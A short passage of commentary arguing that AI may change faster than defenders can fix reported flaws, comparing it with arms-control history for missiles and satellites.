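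Change sometimes makes a technology easier to control. Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they no longer looked like space rockets, and satellites made it easier for governments to check on one another. But AI may change too quickly for defenders to finish responding to any one change. Companies released newer models while most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unfixed. If each new model exposes more flaws before people have repaired the old ones, the dangerous intervals will overlap.
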